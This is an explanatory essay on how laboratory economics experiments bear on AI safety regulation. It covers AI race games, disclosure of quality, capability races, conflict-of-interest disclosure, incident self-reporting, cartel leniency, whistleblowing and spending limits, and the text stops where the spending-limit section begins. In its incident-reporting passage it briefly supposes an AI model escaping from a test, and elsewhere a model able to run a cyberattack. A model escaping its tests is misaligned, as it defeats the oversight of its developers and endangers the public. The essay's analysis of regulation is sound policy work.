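Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in online research, 340 completed the experiment. Twenty-seven failed a test of whether they understood the instructions, and 87 ran out of time in a part of the study other than the race. Four left before the first task, and three never found a partner. In five pairs, one player ran out of time during the race, which ended it for both.

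The loss of 28 percent of the recruits matters more because it was uneven across the three groups. About 66 percent of recruits completed the experiment in the 10 percent group, 81 percent in the 60 percent group and 71 percent in the 90 percent group.

The groups also differed in nationality. Of the 338 people in the main analysis, 44 percent were from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland. But South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10-percent group, 23 percent of the 60-percent group and 43 percent of the 90-percent group.

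Such a large imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, and the session dates help explain it. The researchers ran the 60 percent group in June and July 2024, the 90 percent group from August to October 2024, and the 10 percent group from November 2024 to July 2025. A volunteer's level of risk therefore depended on when they signed up rather than on a random draw at the start of a session. This makes comparing the groups more like comparing companies before and after a law than like the randomised experiment in the first section. The researchers can adjust for nationality, age and sex, but not for differences they did not record.

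### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their study in May 2024, meaning they publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to search the results for a pattern and then claim they were looking for it from the start.

Contrary to the main hypothesis, participants did not play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. From the second round onwards, they played Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group and 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group.

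The researchers also found no support for their hypothesis that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The 10 percent group was not part of the original plan. The researchers added it after seeing that many participants began with an Unsafe move and then responded to their rival, which their first model had not predicted. A revised model suggested that a much lower risk would make a clearer difference. In this group participants played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, and simple tests found the difference from each of the other groups statistically significant. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages leave no doubt.)

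Those tests treat the two players in a pair as independent, although each was watching the other. When the researchers accounted for the pairing and adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Together with the different dates, this leaves only weak evidence that the level of risk affected behaviour.

### Did rivals and falling behind drive unsafe play?

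After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the paper's title comes from these exploratory results. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

This is consistent with people copying their rivals, but the size of the association depends on the analysis. The preregistered type of regression allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout the race, and with it the association is about half as strong and narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Players may have been reacting to how the whole race had gone rather than to the latest move.

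The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest regression that includes the players' positions, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play only when the researchers let the effect of position depend on the previous moves, and mainly after a round in which both players had been Safe. This result was significant only after they also adjusted for each player's first move (p = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated association was reversed.

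The effect of a player's position in the race is hard to interpret because position results from the player's own earlier choices. Players can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the leaders tend to be people who like playing Unsafe. This could hide a real fear of falling behind, but nobody can estimate the size of that fear from these data with much confidence. The researchers describe the results as associations and warn against reading them as causal effects.

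An experimenter could avoid much of the problem by assigning the starting positions. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a laboratory study of research spending, started some players ahead and others behind. It reports the most effort among players who were level and the least among followers, with leaders in between. This differs from the AI race, but the two results need not conflict. Followers in a patent race have to pay for the chance to catch up, and may decide that it isn't worth the money. In the AI race, an Unsafe move brings extra income as well as extra speed, and the risk matters only to a player who wins or ties.

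Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy successful strategies, including some that respond to a rival's last move. It reproduces the broad differences between the three groups, but it fits best when the players' behaviour contains a lot of random variation. The researchers chose the strategies after seeing the same participants' behaviour, so the fit is not an independent test of their explanation.

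### Why this is not yet a test of a rule

The researchers changed only the personal risk of playing Unsafe. No group in the experiment played under a disclosure rule, a reporting rule or a spending limit. The experiment had no regulator to receive reports, and players had no budget to restrict.

The game leaves out even the simple regulation in the original model. Its earnings exactly match the formulas of Han and colleagues for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 when the probability of discovery, p_fo, is zero. Adding the regulation back would be easy, but the penalty would need some thought. Under the original rule, an Unsafe player caught by the regulator would lose at most 2.4 units in that round and could still win 100. A weak result might then reflect the size of the penalty rather than the value of monitoring.

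A setback also took money only from the player who had cut corners, whereas SB 53 and similar laws mainly address harm to people outside the company. Someone who would gamble with their own £2 might be more careful with a stranger's, or less careful if they would never meet the stranger. The experiment gives no evidence either way. A version closer to the economists' model could take money from both players after an accident, or from a bystander.

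The experiment didn't vary disclosure, so we can't tell what would have happened if companies had been able to keep their safety records secret. Immediately after each round, the screen in every group accurately showed both players' moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk, and neither player could withhold this information.

Transparency could make the race safer or more dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest it as one way to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's model of two firms facing a shared disaster also gives it some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that firms in the model find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. But if players copy the moves they see, showing them an Unsafe move could encourage another one. An experimenter could test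 the effect of transparency by hiding the rival's moves and risk from a randomly chosen half of the pairs.

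## What can experiments show about disclosure rules?

Customers and the wider public, as well as rivals, may use what an AI company publishes. Customers may use it to choose a product, while journalists, researchers, politicians and other members of the public may use it to put pressure on the company. Each audience would influence the company differently, so an experiment has to include the one whose influence it is testing. To study customers, a researcher needs buyers who can switch to another company, and to study rivals, she needs companies competing in a race. The public is harder to represent, because it consists mostly of people who could suffer from an accident but have no dealings with the company.

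### Would companies disclose without a rule?

Economists have a well-known argument that good companies will reveal their quality voluntarily. Suppose five companies sell AI products that look identical but are worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens to a customer, depending on their reliability. Each company can either prove its product's value for free or say nothing.

Suppose five companies sell products worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, and customers can't tell which is which unless a company proves its product's value. If all five stay silent, customers will pay the average value of 30 tokens, so the company with the 50-token product can earn more by disclosing. The other four products are worth 25 tokens on average, so the company with the 40-token product does the same. The average then falls to 20, which gives the 30-token company a reason to disclose, and then to 15, which gives the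 20-token company a reason too. Customers can now work out that the one silent company has the worst product. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a disclosure rule would add nothing.

Unravelling requires trustworthy proof that is easy to provide, and customers who treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the second condition with a simple game in which one participant, the sender, has private information and chooses whether to disclose it to another, the receiver, who then acts on what they know.

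Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the example above, customers who paid 25 tokens for a silent company's product would let the two worst companies profit from saying nothing.

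The finding about feedback matters for AI because a reader of a safety report may never learn whether an omitted test would have revealed a danger, whereas someone who buys a bad translation program will soon notice. This makes a disclosure rule more useful than the unravelling argument suggests, provided the rule stops companies from staying silent, which SB 53 does only in part. An experimenter could compare a summary in the company's own words with a fixed form on which the company must write "not tested" where that is true. If receivers mainly fail to notice what is missing, the form should help them.

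### How do customers use information about AI systems?

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied buyers in a simulated market for AI systems. Economists call a bad product that looks like a good one a "lemon". When buyers can't identify the lemons, they pay less for every product, and sellers of good products may leave the market.

The researchers recruited 330 people through Prolific. Each participant made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons 15 percent. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55 percent of the time.

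Participants received £2.50 plus 10 pence for each correct answer, which came to £4.40 on average for about 25 minutes. After each decision, they learned whether it was right, but the computer then replaced the ten systems, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

The market contained ten systems, of which three, six or nine were lemons. For each number of lemons, 50 participants saw only the systems' names and another 50 also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the lemons scored as highly as the good systems. A further 30 participants faced nine lemons with full disclosure. Besides the names and scores, they also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

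The table shows the share of delegated decisions that went to a lemon.

| Lemons among the ten systems | No disclosure | Accuracy score only | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | Not tested |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 7.7% |

Accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems when there were three or six lemons. The scores added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions with three lemons and about 0.8 with six. With nine, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

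Erlei and colleagues conclude that people made poorer use of the scores as lemons became more common. They report that participants chose lemons 15 percentage points too often when there were six lemons and 55 points too often when there were nine. This seems too harsh. With six lemons, two of the six high-scoring systems are lemons, so someone who always picks a high-scoring system will still choose a lemon 33 percent of the time. With nine lemons, the figure is 75 percent. Participants were therefore close to the best they could do with six lemons and about 10 points short of it with nine, which means that most of the decline came from the weakness of the information.

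The scores did not significantly change how often people delegated. Across the groups that saw no scores or only accuracy scores, participants delegated about 60 percent of decisions with three lemons, 48 percent with six and 33 percent with nine. Delegating a third of decisions is still too much with nine lemons, because even a high-scoring system would be right only about 34 percent of the time and most people would do better alone.

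Under full disclosure, participants made the opposite mistake. They could see which system was good, but they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions and so lost the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30. The researchers suggest that people may overrate their own judgement or want to keep control, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations. The exact percentage is also uncertain because this group had only 30 people.

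For a regulator, the results support publishing a simple and reliable score, even if it is incomplete. They don't show whether requiring companies to publish one would lead them to improve their products, because the experimental market had no human sellers, prices were fixed, and the computer displayed every score accurately. Outside the laboratory, published scores have had both good and bad effects. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices. But public report cards in healthcare encouraged providers to select patients according to risk, which can improve a doctor's figures without improving the treatment. An AI company could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

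Participants in this experiment also had a selfish reason to avoid lemons. A customer choosing an AI system to write software has much less reason to care whether the system could help a stranger make a weapon.

### Can rivals know too much about each other?

Competitors also see published information and may react by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examined this possibility with a model of several teams racing to build a very powerful AI.

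Each team has a capability drawn at random from 0 to μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

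Suppose two such hostile teams both know that one is 0.2 ahead in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the other team can overtake it with a level just below 0.7. That gives the other team nearly a 70 percent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore has to reduce its own safety to 0.2, where the other team could win only by abandoning safety completely and making a disaster certain. The leader then wins, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

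In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Public information is therefore dangerous when the teams turn out to be close in capability.

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to be ahead and can be careful. Weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As μ increases, capability matters more compared with cutting corners, and teams are less likely to be weak or to be close in capability. Doubling μ roughly halves the chance that two teams are close but quarters the chance that both are weak, so public information becomes more dangerous than private information at high μ.

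The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| μ | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the bottom row, public information is safer than private information. Capability counts for little there, so weak winners are common. The teams are also less hostile, so the leader can be fully safe with a smaller gap. Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout, but a disclosure rule can't create it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this condition, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now have many ways to measure how capable their models are.

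The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two countries have performance levels k₁ and k₂, after subtracting what they spend on safety, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows the better performer becomes certain to win. In one example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. When m is about 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

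When luck matters more than this, public information is safer. Two countries that know they are close have the most to gain from cutting corners in a decisive race, so they also become careful fastest when cutting corners no longer helps them win. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less in any case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases such as the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built up its own. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. This is a useful warning about claims that nobody can check. But the cases don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it and many other things differed between them. Zizzo's patent-race experiment also showed that people don't always play as the theory of such races predicts. A laboratory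 experiment could test the model more fairly by assigning capabilities at random, showing them to only some of the players, and varying the role of luck.

Both models are about what happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities, not about disclosing safety measures. A published framework may reveal only how a company intends to manage risk, but the test results released with a new AI model can also reveal its capabilities. If a company reports that its AI model can carry out a cyberattack without help, the public learns about a danger and competitors learn how far ahead the company is.

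Transparency about safety could slow a race if companies were willing to be careful as long as their rivals were, and could check what the others were doing in time to respond. It could speed up the race if cutting corners worked best against a careful rival, as it did at the lowest level of risk in the 2026 race experiment. A company that could confirm its rival was being careful would then have more reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to avoid the dangerous outcome, but acknowledge that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

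An experimenter could separate the two effects by dividing players into four groups, which would see a rival's capability, its safety record, both or neither. If the models are right, seeing a rival's capability should do the most harm when the players are close and luck matters little. The models don't predict the effect of seeing the safety record, which is what a disclosure rule is mainly meant to reveal.

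### Can disclosure make the discloser less careful?

A duty to disclose may also change how responsible people feel for what happens next. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers could give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest.

The experiments used guessing games. An adviser gave another participant an estimate of, for example, the value of a jar of coins, and that participant then made a guess. The adviser earned more if the guess was too high. When guessers were told about this incentive, they did not discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more than when the incentive was secret.

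Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe two possible reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may feel entitled to be less restrained because the other person has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate strategically because they expect the other person to discount their advice. An adviser who thinks a jar is worth $15 might normally say $17, but say $21 to someone who seems likely to subtract a few dollars. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in follow-up studies.

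Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias under some conditions. In experiments by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt, it helped when people received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that it helped when the person receiving the advice could have a bad adviser penalised. Sunita Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

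Cain and Banker argue that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to recognise. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value. Many advisers gave estimates outside that range, and feedback often exposed the lie. In the original experiments, the range was usually wide or absent, so a biased adviser could plausibly claim to have made an honest mistake. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a computer always punished a bad adviser once the other participant chose to start sanctions. Church and Kuang acknowledge that punishment would be less certain outside the laboratory.

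Cain helped run the original experiments, so he isn't a neutral judge of their critics, but his objection explains much of the disagreement. Disclosure worked better where the reader could later discover that the discloser had lied and could act on it. Reputation alone may not be enough. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy again used jars of coins to study advisers with reputations to protect. They report that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

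The advisers in the original experiments could not give up their conflict of interest, because the experimenter had built it into their pay. An AI company may be able to fix a safety problem before it has to disclose it, and the prospect of disclosure could prompt it to do so. A fair test for AI would give participants the same option, perhaps by letting them pay to repair a product after seeing its test results.

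### Which findings bear on safety frameworks?

Most victims of the catastrophes that the state laws address would have no dealings with the company, and few would have read its safety framework before choosing a chatbot. The customer experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether frameworks make AI safer. They are more relevant to things that affect customers directly, such as how often a product makes mistakes. Some large business customers may be an exception, since they could be sued if a model they had installed attacked someone.

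Jin and colleagues' result carries over more easily, because it concerns how people interpret missing information. Journalists and officials can make the same mistake as customers. Specialists who read every company's reports will probably be better at spotting gaps, although they rarely get the repeated feedback that would correct their mistakes.

The conflict-of-interest experiments are relevant to the risk summaries that companies write about their own models. Test results are often ambiguous, and the people interpreting them may have jobs and shares that depend on a release, so they can reach a convenient conclusion without lying. According to Cain and Banker, disclosure works least well under these conditions. It is unclear whether a company would also feel freer to take risks after publishing a warning, since a board that answers to lawyers and regulators may react very differently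 from a volunteer in an experiment with a jar of coins.

Frameworks could still influence a company through people who can put pressure on it. California can penalise false statements about compliance, but only if someone notices them. None of the experiments described here included a bystander who buys nothing from the company, loses money in an accident and can read what the company publishes.

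A simple experiment could test whether published safety summaries are more useful when bystanders can check them. In one group, the bystander could only read the company's safety summary. In another, the bystander could also pay for an inspection that catches a false statement half the time. A third group would have the inspection but no published summary. If companies paid for more safety tests only when bystanders had both the summary and the inspection, publication would be useful mainly because it helped people decide what to inspect. That benefit would depend on the chance of catching a false statement, which nobody has yet measured for real AI companies.

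## What can experiments show about reporting rules?

A reporting rule can help a regulator learn about accidents that a company would otherwise keep quiet, but only if the company reports them. The decision to report depends partly on money, and economists have studied that financial side since the 1990s, mostly for pollution and price-fixing.

### When does it pay to report?

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses what happens when people can confess to a harmful act before the authorities detect it. Suppose a regulator catches one polluter in ten and fines those it catches $1,000, so that an offence costs $100 on average. If the regulator charges $100 to anyone who confesses, a polluter who cares only about average costs loses nothing by confessing and has as much reason as before not to pollute. The regulator saves the expense of investigating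 people who confess, and they avoid the risk of a much larger fine.

For an AI company, much of the cost of reporting may not be a fine at all. If it admits that a model escaped from a test, it may face lawsuits, lose customers or have to postpone a release. Call this loss L. If the company conceals the incident, somebody may discover it anyway, with probability p. The company then suffers the same loss plus a penalty F for the concealment. A company that counts only money will report when

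L ≤ p(F + L).

Take a hypothetical incident with L = $5 million, p = 0.5 and F = $1 million. Reporting costs $5 million, while concealment costs 0.5 × ($1 million + $5 million) = $3 million on average, so the company stays silent. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest penalty that makes reporting pay, which is L(1 − p)/p:

| Chance of discovery (p) | Penalty needed if L is $5 million | Penalty needed if L is $1 million |
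|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45 million | $9 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1 million |
| 80% | $1.25 million | $0.25 million |

With a penalty of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, the company would report the $5 million incident only if the chance of discovery were at least 83 percent.

Confidentiality helps by lowering L. If the regulator keeps the report secret and L falls to $1 million, the original $1 million penalty is just enough. The incentive is stronger if only companies that report get this secrecy. Concealing an incident then still costs a company $3 million on average, compared with $1 million for reporting it, because a company that conceals risks both the full public loss and the penalty.

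But the two ways of encouraging reports have opposite effects on how careful the company is. The incident originally cost the company $3 million on average, leaving aside any direct damage, so it would pay up to $600,000 for a safeguard that removed a 20 percent chance of the incident. If the company can report confidentially for $1 million, the safeguard is worth only $200,000. If the regulator instead raises F to $5 million and publishes the reports, the safeguard is worth $1 million.

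### Cheaper confessions and more accidents

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested this trade-off with 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student made a production decision and chose its chance of causing an "accident", from 5 to 95 percent. Safer production earned less, about $2.03 at the lowest risk and $3.16 at the highest.

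Under ordinary enforcement, the computer had a 60 percent chance of auditing each student and fined them $2.50 for any accident it found, so an accident cost $1.50 on average. In other versions, students could commit to reporting any accident in return for a smaller fine. Every student played every version once for money, after three practice rounds. The table gives the expected number of accidents, which the researchers estimated from the students' choices.

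| Fine for a reported accident | Students who chose to report | Reported accidents | All accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting option | – | – | 91.7 |
| $2.35 | 38 | 17.9 | 82.9 |
| $1.50 | 79 | 42.6 | 91.2 |
| $0.97 | 117 | 80.3 | 111.6 |

The results with the $1.50 fine support Kaplow and Shavell. Accidents were almost exactly as common as without a reporting option, while the expected number of audits fell from 108 to 82. Cutting the fine to $0.97 led to many more reports, but students also took less care, and accidents rose 22 percent above the level under ordinary enforcement. Since the same students faced every fine, the increase can't be due to one group being more reckless.

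The students didn't always choose the cheaper option. At $2.35, reporting cost more than concealment on average, yet 38 of them chose it. At $0.97, reporting was clearly cheaper, but 63 refused. Murphy and Stranlund suspect that attitudes to risk explain some of this, but they did not measure them. The stakes were also very small. Under ordinary enforcement, a student interested only in average earnings would have chosen an accident risk of about 30 percent. The students chose 51 percent on average, which cost them only about 8 cents. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cheap reporting can reduce care than it is of the size of the reduction.

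### Does it matter how the regulator asks?

*Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (2012), by Friesen and Gangadharan, isolates the effect of how a reporting duty is worded. At the University of Queensland, 115 participants ran a similar business for 30 rounds and could report accidents in the last 20. The researchers randomly assigned 59 of them to voluntary reporting, in which they answered on the computer after an accident whether they would like to report it. The other 56 had to file a report stating either "I had an accident" or "I did not have an accident".

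Friesen and Gangadharan used the same fines whether reporting was voluntary or compulsory, and set them so that nearly everyone would earn more by hiding an accident. Participants reported 10 percent of accidents under the voluntary rule and 20 percent under the compulsory one. Only 4 percent of participants always told the truth, and about half never reported anything.

The researchers conclude that people dislike lying outright more than keeping quiet. A regulator could use this by requiring a named executive to sign a regular statement that the company has had no reportable incidents, instead of waiting for the company to come forward. This would cost little to try, but relying on it would be unwise because even in the compulsory group, four in five accidents went unreported.

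### Incidents that nobody looks for

A company can report only what it knows about. In three further versions of their experiment, Murphy and Stranlund charged students 20 cents to find out whether they had had an accident, and only those who paid could report one. With a reporting fine of $0.97, the number who chose to report fell from 117 to 94. Finding out can be far more expensive outside the laboratory. Murphy and Stranlund cite Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at four plants.

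The students who didn't check had no legal advantage, because an audit led to the same $2.50 fine whether or not they knew about the accident. But an AI company may be better off not knowing. California's 15-day deadline, for instance, starts when the developer discovers the incident. In the hypothetical case, suppose the penalty F applies only to incidents that the company knew about. An incident it never notices costs it 0.5 × $5 million = $2.5 million on average, because an outsider may still reveal it. An incident it finds and reports costs $5 million, plus the cost of the search. Raising F doesn't give the company more reason to look, because F doesn't apply to incidents it never notices.

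Companies have reasons to look for accidents, such as preventing a worse one later, but a duty to report what they find may discourage them from looking. An experiment that tells every participant about every accident can't test for this. A better experiment would let participants choose how closely to monitor their product and would compare a duty to report with a duty to monitor and report.

Defining a reportable incident causes a similar difficulty. In these experiments the computer announced that an accident had happened, so nobody could argue about whether it counted. California itself considered the attack on Hugging Face to be below its reporting threshold. If a company thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will consider an incident reportable, it expects to pay only half of F when the incident comes to light, so the penalty in the hypothetical case would have to rise from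 $5 million to $10 million. Near misses, where nothing harmful has happened yet, are probably the hardest to define, and participants in these experiments could report only completed accidents.

### When a partner may report first

In a cartel, companies that should compete agree to keep prices high, and each can betray the others. Many competition authorities therefore reduce or waive the fine for a member that reports the cartel, a policy called leniency. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) tested such policies on 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome.

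Participants played in pairs, each choosing a price from 0 to 12. If both competed, they would charge 3 and earn 100 points each, while if both charged 9 they would earn 180 each. But a player who secretly charged 7 against a partner's 9 would earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. Before setting prices, they could agree to discuss them, which counted as forming a cartel. Except where cartels were legal, every cartel had a 10 percent chance of being detected in each round, and if it was, each member lost 200 points.

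Either player could also report the cartel, before or after seeing the partner's price. Under ordinary fines, a player who reported still paid the full amount. Under leniency, a lone reporter paid nothing. Under the reward policy, a lone reporter also received the partner's 200-point fine.

| | Cartels legal | Fines | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to form a cartel that pairs took | 71.6% | 31.5% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
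| Cartels reported, per round | – | 9.2% | 50.7% | 93.7% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price within cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Leniency led to far more reports and fewer cartels, but the surviving cartels charged more, so average prices were about the same as when cartels were legal. Under ordinary fines, some players reported a partner who had undercut them, even though they lost 200 points too. The threat of being reported kept cartels together. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report in some of the Rome sessions, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6.

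Rewards for reporting lowered prices the most, and players reported 118 of 120 cartels in their first round. Many players had agreed to talk only to undercut their partner and collect the reward. If a regulator paid for reports of AI incidents, people might likewise provoke incidents in order to report them.

An AI company has no co-conspirator when its own model misbehaves, so the numbers don't apply directly to AI incidents. But p still includes the chance that somebody else reports the incident. In a later experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, found that with leniency a high fine deterred cartels even when the authorities had no chance of detecting one themselves, because participants feared that their partners would report them. After an AI incident, a victim, a cloud provider or an employee could make the report.

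Cartel experiments also bear on L. In one by Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues, companies could escape the public fine by reporting but could still be sued by their victims. These private claims led to fewer cartels but made the remaining ones more stable, since confessing was now expensive. The added stability disappeared when the researchers protected the reporter from the claims as well. An AI company might similarly hesitate to send a confidential report if it expected a court to make the report public in a lawsuit.

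### Will employees speak up?

Employees will often know about an incident before any outsider, and several experiments have tested how to get them to report it. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards, fines for insiders who stay silent, and even a simple instruction to report all increased whistleblowing. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, saw little sign that rewards backfire by making a moral act feel like a transaction.

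*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested the effect of protecting employees from dismissal. In the experiment, an employer could commit fraud, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. Protection led to more reports but mostly did not bring the gains in detecting and deterring fraud that the researchers had predicted.

One reason was that prosecutors responded less often to reports from protected employees. They had some reason to doubt these reports, because an unproductive employee could keep a job by making a false accusation, but false accusations did not fully explain their reaction. Suppose that protection raises the chance of a report from 30 to 50 percent but lowers the chance that the regulator acts on it from 80 to 48 percent. The chance of discovery is then 24 percent with or without protection. An experiment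 on AI reporting therefore needs someone in the regulator's role who must decide which reports to investigate.

Whistleblower protection may also affect how people work together. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) gave a manager the chance to embezzle money from a third party. The manager then played a trust game with an employee who could report the embezzlement. In an earlier version of the paper, Wallmeier (2023) concludes that protection could deter wrongdoing but also damage cooperation between managers and employees.

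*Whistleblowing and competition* (Ioannidis, 2025) describes the experiment closest to an AI race. Ioannidis preregistered the study and recruited 240 people at the universities of Birmingham and Cambridge. Each session had six members of the public and three firms, each with a manager and two employees. A manager could double the firm's surplus either by solving multiplication problems or by breaking the law, which took 20 units from each member of the public. An employee could give up 25 units to have the manager fined 70. In half the sessions the firms also competed, and the firm with the largest surplus gained 50 percent while the others lost 25 percent.

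Managers broke the law in 8.3 percent of decisions without competition and 22.6 percent with it. Employees chose to blow the whistle 30.7 percent of the time without competition and 25.7 percent with it. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.051 and p = 0.11), and only 24 people in each condition were managers. The estimates are compatible with competition reducing whistleblowing by as much as 12 percentage points, so they don't show that it has no effect. Competition reduced whistleblowing among the Birmingham participants but not the Cambridge ones, which Ioannidis says could be due to chance or an unmeasured difference between the two groups.

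### What does a rise in reports mean?

A regulator that receives 40 reports in a year can't tell from that count whether companies reported 80 percent of 50 incidents or 20 percent of 200. The industry is much safer in the first case.

Researchers can tell these cases apart in a laboratory because the computer records every accident, including the ones participants hide. In Murphy and Stranlund's experiment, reducing the fine for a reported accident from $2.35 to $0.97 multiplied the number of reports by about 4.5. Most of the increase came from greater honesty, with the share of accidents that students reported rising from 22 to 72 percent. But the total number of accidents also rose by 35 percent. If the students had been as careful as before, the same increase in honesty would have produced about 60 reports instead of 80.

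In the cartel experiment, members were much more likely to report cartels under leniency than under ordinary fines, and cartels existed less often, 26 percent of the time compared with 58 percent. Bigoni and colleagues warn against judging a real leniency policy by how many cartels it uncovers, because a very generous policy could attract many confessions while also encouraging companies to form cartels.

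Companies can also file more reports without telling the regulator much. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Murphy and Stranlund cite a study by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that the policy increased self-reporting but that the reported violations were minor compared with those the agency uncovered itself. A test of AI reporting should therefore include incidents of different severity and record which ones participants choose to report.

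Random inspections could help a real regulator estimate the total number of incidents, which experimenters in a laboratory already know. In Murphy and Stranlund's version without reporting, audits of a random 60 percent of students would be expected to find 55 accidents, and dividing 55 by 0.6 gives the true total of about 92. An AI regulator could do the same with a random sample of companies' test logs, if the logs were complete and inspectors could recognise incidents in them. Serious incidents are probably too rare for a sample to give a good estimate, so the method would be most useful for the smaller failures that a wider definition of an incident would include.

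## What can experiments show about spending limits?

A spending limit may not reduce spending, because each company decides how much to spend partly by guessing what its rivals will do, and a limit changes those guesses. In one well-known economic model, a limit encourages the weaker of two rivals so much that the two spend more in total than they would without it. Researchers have tested versions of this model on volunteers, though to study lobbying, election campaigns and research contests rather than AI.

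### How can a limit increase spending?

The model is an all-pay auction, a contest in which the highest spender wins and every competitor loses what it spends. Lobbying works roughly like this, because a lobbyist who loses can't get the money back. A race to develop AI is similar in that a company can't recover the cost of training a model that a rival has beaten.

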